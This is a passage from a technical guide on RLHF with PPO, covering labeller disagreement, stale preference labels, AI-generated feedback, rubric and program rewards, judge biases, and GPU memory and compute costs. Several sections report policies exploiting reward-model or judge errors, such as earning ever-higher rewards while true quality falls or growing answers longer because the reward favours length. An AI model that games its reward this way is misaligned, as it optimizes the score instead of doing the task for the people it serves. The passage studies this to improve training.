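In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves only 73% of the time. This suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain agreement rates like the 72.6% among InstructGPT's training labellers.

Disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability

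$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would match individual labels only 84% of the time, and the ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. InstructGPT's reward model reached 72.4%, so its real error rate was well below the 28% that this figure seems to imply.

Random mistakes also shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. If two answers have a true score gap of 2, people prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the better answer wins only 73% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1. It still ranks the answers correctly, but halving every gap has the same effect on PPO's objective as doubling $\beta$, so the policy changes less. Lowering $\beta$ can correct for this.

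The lost information is harder to recover. When two answers are closely matched, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the labellers' average preference to 60% of its true size. Detecting that preference with the same confidence then takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many labels. This would raise the cost of a $61,000 dataset to about $170,000, so paying for more careful labellers can be cheaper.

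Extra labels do not fix errors that most labellers share. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. But he also lists several human biases, including a preference for long answers and flattery. In the DPO comparison, training on 34,269 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

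### Why labels go stale

As PPO moves the policy away from the supervised model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues show that more labels on the supervised model's answers may not solve this. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training makes it as accurate as possible on those answers, but the best fit for the new policy's answers is generally different, even with unlimited labels.

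*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly retraining a chat model in production, tested reward models on batches of labels collected after their training. The models picked the preferred answer about 55–60% of the time in one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another, where guessing gives 50%. Disagreement between labellers probably explains part of the low accuracy, but accuracy on a batch rose consistently once the reward model had trained on it. Accuracy on earlier batches stayed stable or improved slightly as new ones arrived, which the paper attributes to keeping the labelling instructions consistent.

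For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, drawing new pairs from the latest chat models so that the reward model stayed accurate on current answers. As the models improved, the pairs became harder to judge. The share that labellers marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, and clear preferences became rarer. A label from a late batch is therefore probably weaker evidence of which answer is better, even though it covers the answers on which the reward model most needs training.

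Meta continued to collect new preference labels each round for Llama 3. It trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If that practice carries over to PPO, a team that trains a reward model can reuse old labels for longer than it could with DPO.

Labelling contracts reflect the same need for fresh answers. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts a smaller one at about $500,000. At $1 to $10 each, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels. Teams usually discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. If their training software isn't ready when the labels arrive, the data can go stale before they use it.

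### Getting more from each label

Some methods adapt the reward model to the new policy without buying new labels. Ackermann and colleagues pause PPO, retrain the reward model on the original pairs with more weight on answers that the current policy is likely to write, and then continue. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, this achieved a 73.6% win rate against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

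The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. The method also replaces the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest policy at each pause. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also all close to 1, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of a million into about 1.01.

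*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster PPO training when the reward model keeps adapting to the policy's current answers.

Larger savings may come from choosing which answers to label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) compared two ways of spending labels on a 9-billion-parameter model. The offline version collected all its labels before training, using answers from the supervised model. The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it sampled sixteen answers and requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the online version matched the offline version with 200,000. At $1 to $10 per label, the cost would fall from $200,000–$2 million to $20,000–$200,000.

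The saving is uncertain for a team that uses PPO and human labellers, because Asghari and colleagues trained the policy with a variant of REINFORCE and took their labels from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same reward model judged the results. Their projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates well beyond their data. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would also take over 300 rounds of labelling and updating. That is too many for weekly deliveries from a vendor, so the team would need labellers working alongside the training run.

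### Which labels still need people

Lambert says researchers have not established in which domains AI labels are better than human ones. *RLTHF* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on how to divide labeling between AI and humans. On Reddit summaries, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat the supervised model 59.2% of the time, close to the 60.2% for human labels. On HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, the model trained on AI labels won 49.2% of the time, no better than the supervised model, while the one trained on human labels won 55.7%.

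The researchers then had people label only a targeted 6% or 7% of the pairs, used these labels to correct a reward model, and relabelled the whole dataset with that model. This beat full human labelling on both datasets, and the researchers suggest that one reason is noise in the human labels. For 60,908 pairs, labelling 7% by hand would cost about $4,300 to $43,000, plus less than $600 for AI labels on the rest. The experiments used DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, so they don't show that PPO would gain as much or that people would prefer the results.

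For expert domains, the main evidence is that labs keep paying for expert judgement, which suggests it is still worth its price for some tasks, but the spending covers much more than preference labels. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates, who grade models' answers. 虎嗅网 reports that model companies now test whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist suppliers of messy data.

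The Chatbot Arena votes show that safety labels need clear instructions as well as people. For Llama 2, Meta collected safety and helpfulness comparisons separately, and its labellers also recorded whether each answer was safe. A comparison alone doesn't show whether an answer is safe, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

Questions about contested values pose a different problem because they may have no correct label. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another. A reward model that fits this split exactly learns a score gap of about 0.41. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective multiplies the relative probability of the majority's answer by $e^{20}$, or several hundred million, so it almost never gives the minority's answer. To find such splits before training, a team has to collect several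 labels per pair from the people whose views it wants the model to reflect, which multiplies the cost of labeling those pairs.

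## Replacing human labels with synthetic feedback

PPO needs one number at the end of each answer, and it updates the model the same way whether that number comes from a person's choices, a model or a program. A team can therefore replace its labellers without changing the algorithm. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly in order of how much human judgement they remove.

| Source of the reward | What happens during PPO | What people still supply |
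| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI labels pairs | A reward model trained on the AI's choices scores each answer | Prompts, labelling instructions and often some human labels |
| An AI judge scores answers | The judge gives every sampled answer a number | Prompts and scoring instructions |
| An AI judge applies a rubric | The judge checks every sampled answer against written criteria | Prompts, and the criteria or a way to check them |
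| A program checks answers | The program runs tests or compares the answer with a known one | Problems with known answers or tests |

### AI labels for a reward model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the reward model but has a language model pick the better answer in each pair. It began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful answers. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

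The first stage produces a better starting policy. The researchers took an assistant trained only to be helpful, which readily went along with harmful requests, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had generated the rest. After each answer, the researchers instructed the assistant to criticize its answer based on a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite it. In one example, the assistant first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and its rewritten answer advised against this. The researchers repeated this process four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

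In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became the label, so a label could be 0.8 instead of a plain win or loss. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

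Fractional labels affect how far apart the reward model places two answers. If the label says that the first answer wins with probability $q$, the training loss for that pair is lowest when

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A label of 0.8 sets a target gap of 1.39 between the scores of the two responses, while a label of 1 pushes the scores apart without limit. In the experiments, fractional labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.41.

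Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of the advantage may come from a change in instructions, because these crowdworkers had to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the older human labels came from a period when evasive answers tended to win. Training for too long made the policy harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and is far quicker than collecting new labels.

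### AI labels compared with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI feedback more directly on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Each task already had a dataset of human preferences. The researchers relabelled the response pairs with Google's PaLM 2 Large, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family.

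To label a pair, PaLM 2 Large first explained the strengths of the two answers, and the researchers then read off its probabilities for "1" and "2". They did this twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the results. Human evaluators judged the final policies:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels against supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against supervised model | 73% | 64% |
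| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labels from a policy-sized model against supervised model | 68% | – |
| Direct scoring against supervised model | 74% | 66% |
| Direct scoring against labels from a policy-sized model | 60% | – |

The differences between human and AI labels in the first three rows are not statistically significant. For harmless conversation, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the supervised model. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

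Lee and colleagues trained the policies with a modified version of REINFORCE that had a learned value model, rather than with PPO, because they considered REINFORCE simpler and effective enough. Their results are therefore evidence about the source of the labels. PPO would use the same reward models, so similar results are plausible, but the experiment did not test how errors in AI labels affect PPO's repeated, clipped updates.

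PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of the summary pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8%, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same dataset, but this comparison favours the AI because they kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. AI labels beat human ones on harmlessness, so low agreement with human labels doesn't always mean that the AI's labels are worse.

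In the fourth row of the table, the labeller was Extra-Small, the same size as the policy. It agreed with people much less often, but the policy trained on its labels beat the supervised model 68% of the time, and the difference from 71% is not statistically significant. Some of the labeller's errors were probably close to random, and a reward model trained on thousands of pairs can average those out.

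### AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) instead used AI labels to find out cheaply which training method works best. Their simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of what they paid crowdworkers. Human labels for their 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000.

A simulation of human labelling has to reproduce the disagreement between people as well as their average opinion. To do this, AlpacaFarm created 13 simulated labellers from different models and prompts, then flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Before the flips, the simulated labellers agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

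The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with several methods, once on simulated labels and once on human ones. The scores show how often judges preferred each model to Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Simulated labellers judged the first column and people judged the second:

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
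| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Best-of-1,024 samples 1,024 answers from the unchanged model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers chosen this way. PPO was the best of the training methods run on human labels, but these did not include DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation. Across all the systems tested, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

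The simulated labels that predicted the ranking so well were poor for training a model to deploy. When people judged the policies, PPO on these noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO won 50% with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which are much more consistent, and 55% with human labels. Human labels were therefore clearly better than synthetic ones, unlike in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. One possible reason is that the crowdworkers who judged the policies came from the same small pool that had labelled the training data.

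The single GPT-4 prompt was also a poor guide to how long to train. With human labels or noisy simulated ones, quality rose and then fell as the policy's reward increased. With GPT-4's labels, quality seemed to keep rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. Consistent AI labels are therefore better for training the final policy, but a team that uses them for both training and evaluation may stop training too late.

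### Scoring answers directly during training

A reward model trained on AI labels goes stale just as one trained on human labels does. Lee and colleagues avoid this with direct-RLAIF, which has no preference pairs and no trained reward model. The judge reads each new answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probability for each rating:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

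If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The method then rescales scores to a range of -1 to 1, and a linear rescaling would give this answer about 0.36. The weighted average can separate two answers even when the judge's most likely rating for both is 7.

A policy trained on direct scores from PaLM 2 Extra-Small beat the supervised summarizer 74% of the time. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained on the same model's pairwise labels. In helpful conversation, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and training still produced a policy that beat the original 66% of the time. A model can therefore contain information about quality that its own answers do not yet reflect.

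Saving labels this way takes more compute, because the judge has to run on every rollout. At a cent per call, judging the two million answers in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs would cost $20,000, about 33 times as much as having the same judge label 60,000 pairs. A small judge running on the team's own hardware would cost less.

Scoring answers separately can also produce different preferences from choosing between them in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a pairwise ranking in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), preferences derived from separate AI scores matched human labels more often than pairwise AI choices did, on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports separate scoring, although the human labels in that test were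 pairwise choices.

### Judging against a written rubric

A rating from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric divides the decision into smaller ones, each with its own weight. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A question about combining two medicines might have three criteria: the answer names the right risk (weight 5), tells the user when to seek help (3) and avoids jargon (2). An answer that meets the first and third scores 0.7. A person reviewing the run can see why, which is harder with a reward model's score. The criteria can differ from prompt to prompt, so someone has to write them for thousands of prompts or have a model do it.

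*RightDiff* (2026) describes how to train a judge that writes its own rubrics. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, produces the training examples in four steps. It lists the differences between two answers and marks which ones matter, writes criteria for the prompt without seeing the answers, checks both answers against each criterion, and then picks the better answer. The researchers discard any example whose final choice contradicts the existing preference label or whose quotations do not appear word for word in the answers. The new judge's training data therefore still depends on earlier labels, some of which people checked.

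Ivison and colleagues provide some evidence that AI feedback works better when the AI scores each quality of an answer separately. The UltraFeedback dataset contains an overall AI score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Training with DPO on preferences from the overall scores led to a benchmark average of 60.3, compared with 61.0 when the preferences came from the average of the separate scores. The answers were the same, so the 0.7-point gain came from how they were scored.

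### Programs that check answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It might check the final answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this checkable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. People or existing datasets supply the problems and the solutions or tests, but nobody has to compare the model's answers with each other.

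The change makes the critic's output easier to interpret. Without a KL penalty or discount, the ideal critic predicts the probability that a partly written answer will turn out correct. If it predicts 0.3, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.7 when the answer is correct and -0.3 when it is wrong.

A checkable reward covers only what the program tests. It gives full reward to a correct solution reached by faulty reasoning, and no program can test whether a reply to a grieving user is tactful. Rubrics can fill some of these gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It also reports an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

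Some methods also do without the known solutions. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, sampled five answers to each problem from an existing model and used the most common answer as the solution if at least three agreed. Many of these solutions were wrong. They then trained two models on them and measured average accuracy on seven maths, science and factual benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
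| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 38.1% |

Plain PPO made the weaker model worse and did not improve the stronger one. VRPO is a version of PPO with a modified critic. One change limits how much information about the text the critic can use, so it is less able to fit random errors in the reward. The other adds a training loss based on a frozen language model's predictions, mainly at tokens where those predictions are uncertain. In Zhu and colleagues' own table, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with no critic, beat plain PPO on both models and came within 1.5 points of VRPO. This suggests that a strong critic is not essential when rewards are noisy, contrary to their conclusion.

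### Synthetic datasets under DPO and PPO

AI labels are now common in public datasets. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets by using each to train a model with DPO. The model's benchmark average was 56.8 before this training. Afterwards, it was between 56.9 and 61.0 with the synthetic datasets, between 51.5 and 58.1 with the human-labelled ones, and 56.9 and 57.8 with two datasets based on website votes. UltraFeedback was the best synthetic dataset, and HH-RLHF was the best human-labelled one.

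UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so UltraFeedback's 2.9-point lead can't be attributed to AI labels alone. AlpacaFarm's two datasets are more closely matched. Training on its human labels gave a score of 56.2, compared with 56.9 for its GPT-4 labels, although the GPT-4 set had twice as many examples. Some of the benchmarks also use a model as the judge, which may favour policies trained on a model's preferences. Most of UltraFeedback's gain was in truthfulness and instruction following, while factual knowledge did not improve.

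The researchers then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | People | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |

PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points. The lead was larger on UltraFeedback, which has synthetic labels, than on the human-labeled HH-RLHF, but it was smaller on the synthetic Nectar than on the human-labeled Chatbot Arena. The dataset mattered more than the algorithm, since DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets.

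PPO's lead over DPO also varied by skill, averaging 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but PPO trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety is misleading because it comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO badly damaged the model's safety and PPO damaged it less. On the other four datasets, the two methods differed in safety by less than a point.

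### What improves with scale

Claims that synthetic feedback "scales" can refer to more labels, a stronger judge, a larger reward model or longer training, and the evidence differs for each.

More labels of the same kind helped a little. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on three large datasets, both in full and cut down to 60,908 examples. The full versions raised the benchmark average by 0.8 points for Nectar (three times as many examples), 0.3 for HH-RLHF (2.6 times) and 1.1 for StackExchange (eight times). Switching from the reduced Nectar to UltraFeedback, at the same size, raised the average by 2.6 points. Cheap labels therefore help more by letting a team try several datasets or labelling instructions than by adding volume.

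A stronger labeller gives labels closer to human ones, as the PaLM 2 results show. Lee and colleagues also trained two policies that differed only in how well the AI labels matched human ones, and the policy with the better labels won significantly more often. However, replacing a labeller the size of the policy with the largest one raised the win rate by only three points. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues that a small model is often good enough. It proposes training a weak labeller on some human-labelled pairs, then using it to label a much larger set.

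Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, both trained on UltraFeedback. When the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers, the larger one raised the average score from 56.9 to 61.1. After PPO, the policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although its score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 53% to 58%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, moving from a reward model of the same size as the policy to a larger one added 0.9 points. A larger reward model is therefore most likely to help when the goal is a skill such as maths.

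Training longer against a fixed source of feedback is the least reliable way to scale. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, more PPO training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, but lowered scores on GSM8K and on a test of following precise instructions.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against two kinds of judge with 1.7 billion parameters, one that reasoned in writing before its verdict and one that didn't. It then evaluated the policies with a far larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b declined as training went on. Scores for the policies trained with the non-reasoning judge fell very low, while scores for those trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher and fell less.

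Zhu and colleagues saw a similar collapse with PPO on customer-service conversations, using a reward model trained on labelled dialogues. The model scored 85.9% before training. By the end, its average score was 40.1% with plain PPO, 36.2% with GRPO and 83.8% with VRPO. VRPO had peaked at 88.1%, so it mattered when training stopped even with its modified critic. Answers grew much longer under PPO and GRPO because the reward model favoured length.

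### Biases inherited from the judge

The main objection to AI labels is that the policy learns any bias in the judge. Lee and colleagues warn that training may even amplify these biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment. A low $\beta$ makes such amplification possible. If a judge's bias toward bulleted lists adds 0.05 to an answer's score, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies the relative probability of answers with lists by about 12, even if they are no better.

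Another objection is that the benefits of AI feedback may be overstated, as Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models learned first from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. The second step improved win rates, often by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the two-step process for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing, even though GPT-4 also judged the results, which should have favoured training on its preferences.

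Sharma and colleagues used DPO, but their explanation also applies to PPO, even though PPO samples fresh answers. They built a toy problem with 100 possible answers, in which a strong teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. They fitted a reward model to 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labelled by the true reward, and calculated the optimum of the penalized objective that PPO maximizes. Imitating the teacher still gave a higher expected reward, because the student's pairs contained almost no good answers. A lower $\beta$ would let the policy move further, but would also let it exploit errors in the reward model.

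A team that plans to run PPO on a strong model's labels should therefore first try fine-tuning on that model's answers. This may also be cheaper, since a judge has to read two full answers to produce one label. It isn't possible when there is no stronger model to imitate, but direct-RLAIF shows that feedback can still help then. Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human labels, because people often find it easier to recognize a detailed answer than to write one.

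Some judge biases have partial remedies. Smaller judges, for example, often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging over both orders gives a label of 0.5, which wastes the comparison but doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) instead has a 13-billion-parameter judge answer the prompt itself, criticize the two candidates by comparison with its own answer, and then choose. The judge's answer gives it a fixed point of reference, but any mistake in that answer can carry over into the label.

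Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one principle for every label. In one of the datasets behind *RightDiff*, each pair consists of a working program and a copy with a bug inserted. Comments and other surface clues are removed so the judge can't learn to recognize the broken version by its style.

Biases that people and models share are harder to remove. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated labellers preferred longer answers, and PPO more than doubled the model's average output length. Checking the AI labels against human ones would not have revealed this bias, and discarding the AI labels that disagreed would not have removed it, because the human labels contained it too.

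## Counting the memory and computing time

Synthetic feedback can cut the price of a run's labels to a few hundred dollars, which often leaves computing as the main expense. That expense depends on how much memory the models need, which sets the minimum number of GPUs (the processors that train language models), and on how long each update takes.

### The memory sum

Most teams train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter. In standard mixed precision, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the two averages. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. The table applies these figures to a run in which every model has 8 billion parameters.

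| Model | Bytes per parameter | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 16 | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 128 GB | – | – |
| Reference model | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB | – |
| Total | | 288 GB | 160 GB | 144 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and GRPO needs 44% less than PPO. Gradients and Adam's extra copies take up 224 of PPO's 288 GB, so memory use depends much more on how many models are trained than on how many are loaded. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts PPO's requirement at about 4N, where N is the policy's parameter count, but this doesn't separate trained models from frozen ones, and four frozen 8-billion-parameter models would take only 64 GB. *VinePPO* (2024) gives a more useful figure of 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its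 optimizer, or 16 bytes per parameter.

### Working memory

The sum leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores to compute gradients. It also leaves out the generation cache, which saves the model from reprocessing earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so 128 answers of 4,000 tokens each need 67 GB.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) measured PPO on eight H100s (GPUs with 80 GB each), with Llama 3.1 8B as policy, critic and reward model. Memory use peaked at 75.1 GB per GPU. Dividing the sum evenly across the GPUs gives 36 GB each, so working memory took up about half of the peak. The peak fell to 54.8 GB when a frozen reward model, trained to give meaningful scores to unfinished answers, also served as the critic. The sum accounts for 16 GB of the saving per GPU, and the other 4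 GB probably came from activations that the critic no longer had to store.

Memory use also depends on how the software divides the models between GPUs. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO on Llama 2 7B ran out of memory on four 80 GB A100s, although the four models should need only 252 GB of the 320 GB available. The experiment used ZeRO-2, which splits gradients and optimizer data across GPUs but keeps a full copy of the weights on each one. Each GPU would therefore need 56 GB for the weights of all four models and 49 GB for its share of the gradients and optimizer data, a total of 105 GB on an 80 GB GPU.

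ReMax, the method they proposed, is a version of REINFORCE with no critic. It compares the reward of each sampled answer with that of the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. By the same calculation, ReMax needs about 67 GB per GPU, and it did fit in memory. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that it used about 46% less memory than PPO, close to the calculated 44%.

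### Ways to shrink the sum

| Change to the 8-billion-parameter PPO run | Total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 288 GB |
| A program replaces the reward model | 272 GB |
| No KL penalty, so no reference model | 272 GB |
| The critic has 1 billion parameters | 176 GB |
| The frozen reward model doubles as the critic | 160 GB |
| Adapters on the policy and the critic | 67 GB |
| Adapters, with no separate reference or reward model | 35 GB |
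| Two adapters on one shared model | 19 GB |

The last three rows use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters. Each adapter is assumed to have 1% as many parameters as the model. The policy is the original model plus an adapter, so switching the adapter off recovers the reference model. The critic and reward model can share weights in the same way.

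Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured these savings with Llama 7B in *Efficient RLHF*. Their version of PPO, called Hydra-PPO, uses two adapters on one shared model.

| Method | Batch size | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, all parameters trained (estimate) | 1 | 112 GB | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with adapters | 1 | 53 GB | 68 GB | 18.8 |
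| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 16 GB | 71 GB | 6.5 |

Hydra-PPO used about the same total memory as PPO with adapters but processed four samples at once, which cut the time per sample by 65%.

Sharing one model did not clearly harm quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-PPO had a higher average win rate than PPO with separate models for Llama 7B (55.5% against 50.7%) but a lower one for the smaller OPT 1.3B (52.3% against 56.6%). Sharing a single adapter between the policy and the critic was worse, with a win rate of 46.5% for Llama 7B, below the supervised model's. The researchers considered PPO without adapters too expensive to run, so their results can't show how much adapters reduce quality.

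A smaller critic saves the most memory when the policy is large. *ReaL* (2024) tests its training system with a 70-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter critic. That critic takes 112 GB, whereas one as large as the policy would take 1,120 GB.

### Where the time goes

Running a model on one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about 6. If all models are the same size and PPO makes one pass over its rollouts, the totals are:

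| Phase | PPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating the answers | 2 | 2 |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 2 | 2 |
| Computing the reference model's probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Recomputing the policy's probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Making the critic's predictions | 2 | – |
| Training the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Training the critic | 6 | – |
| Total operations per parameter per token | 22 | 14 |

Generation is only 9% of PPO's arithmetic but can take most of the time, because a model has to write its tokens one after another. In training, the GPU processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. To generate each token, the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes at least 48 seconds on one GPU, however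 fast the arithmetic is.

Generating many answers together makes better use of each read of the model's weights, but the GPU also has to read every answer's cache, which grows with each token. Doubling the length of the answers doubles both the number of reads and the average size of the cache, so reading the cache takes four times as long. The round also can't continue until its longest answer is finished. If most answers stop at 2,000 tokens and one runs to 10,000, the GPUs are nearly idle for most of the generation phase.

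With short answers, training the critic can still take longer than generation. In the 2023 ReMax experiments, where samples were 512 tokens long, each PPO iteration took 5.1 seconds for generation and 52.9 for training. Each ReMax iteration took 10.6 seconds for generation and 25.8 for training, and a full pass over the data took 2.8 hours, compared with 6.0 for PPO. In these runs both methods moved optimizer data out of GPU memory, which slows training. PPO needed this to fit on the four GPUs, but ReMax did not, and without it ReMax's training phase took 10.9 seconds.

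Li and colleagues' rough formula for one iteration shows when the advantage reverses:

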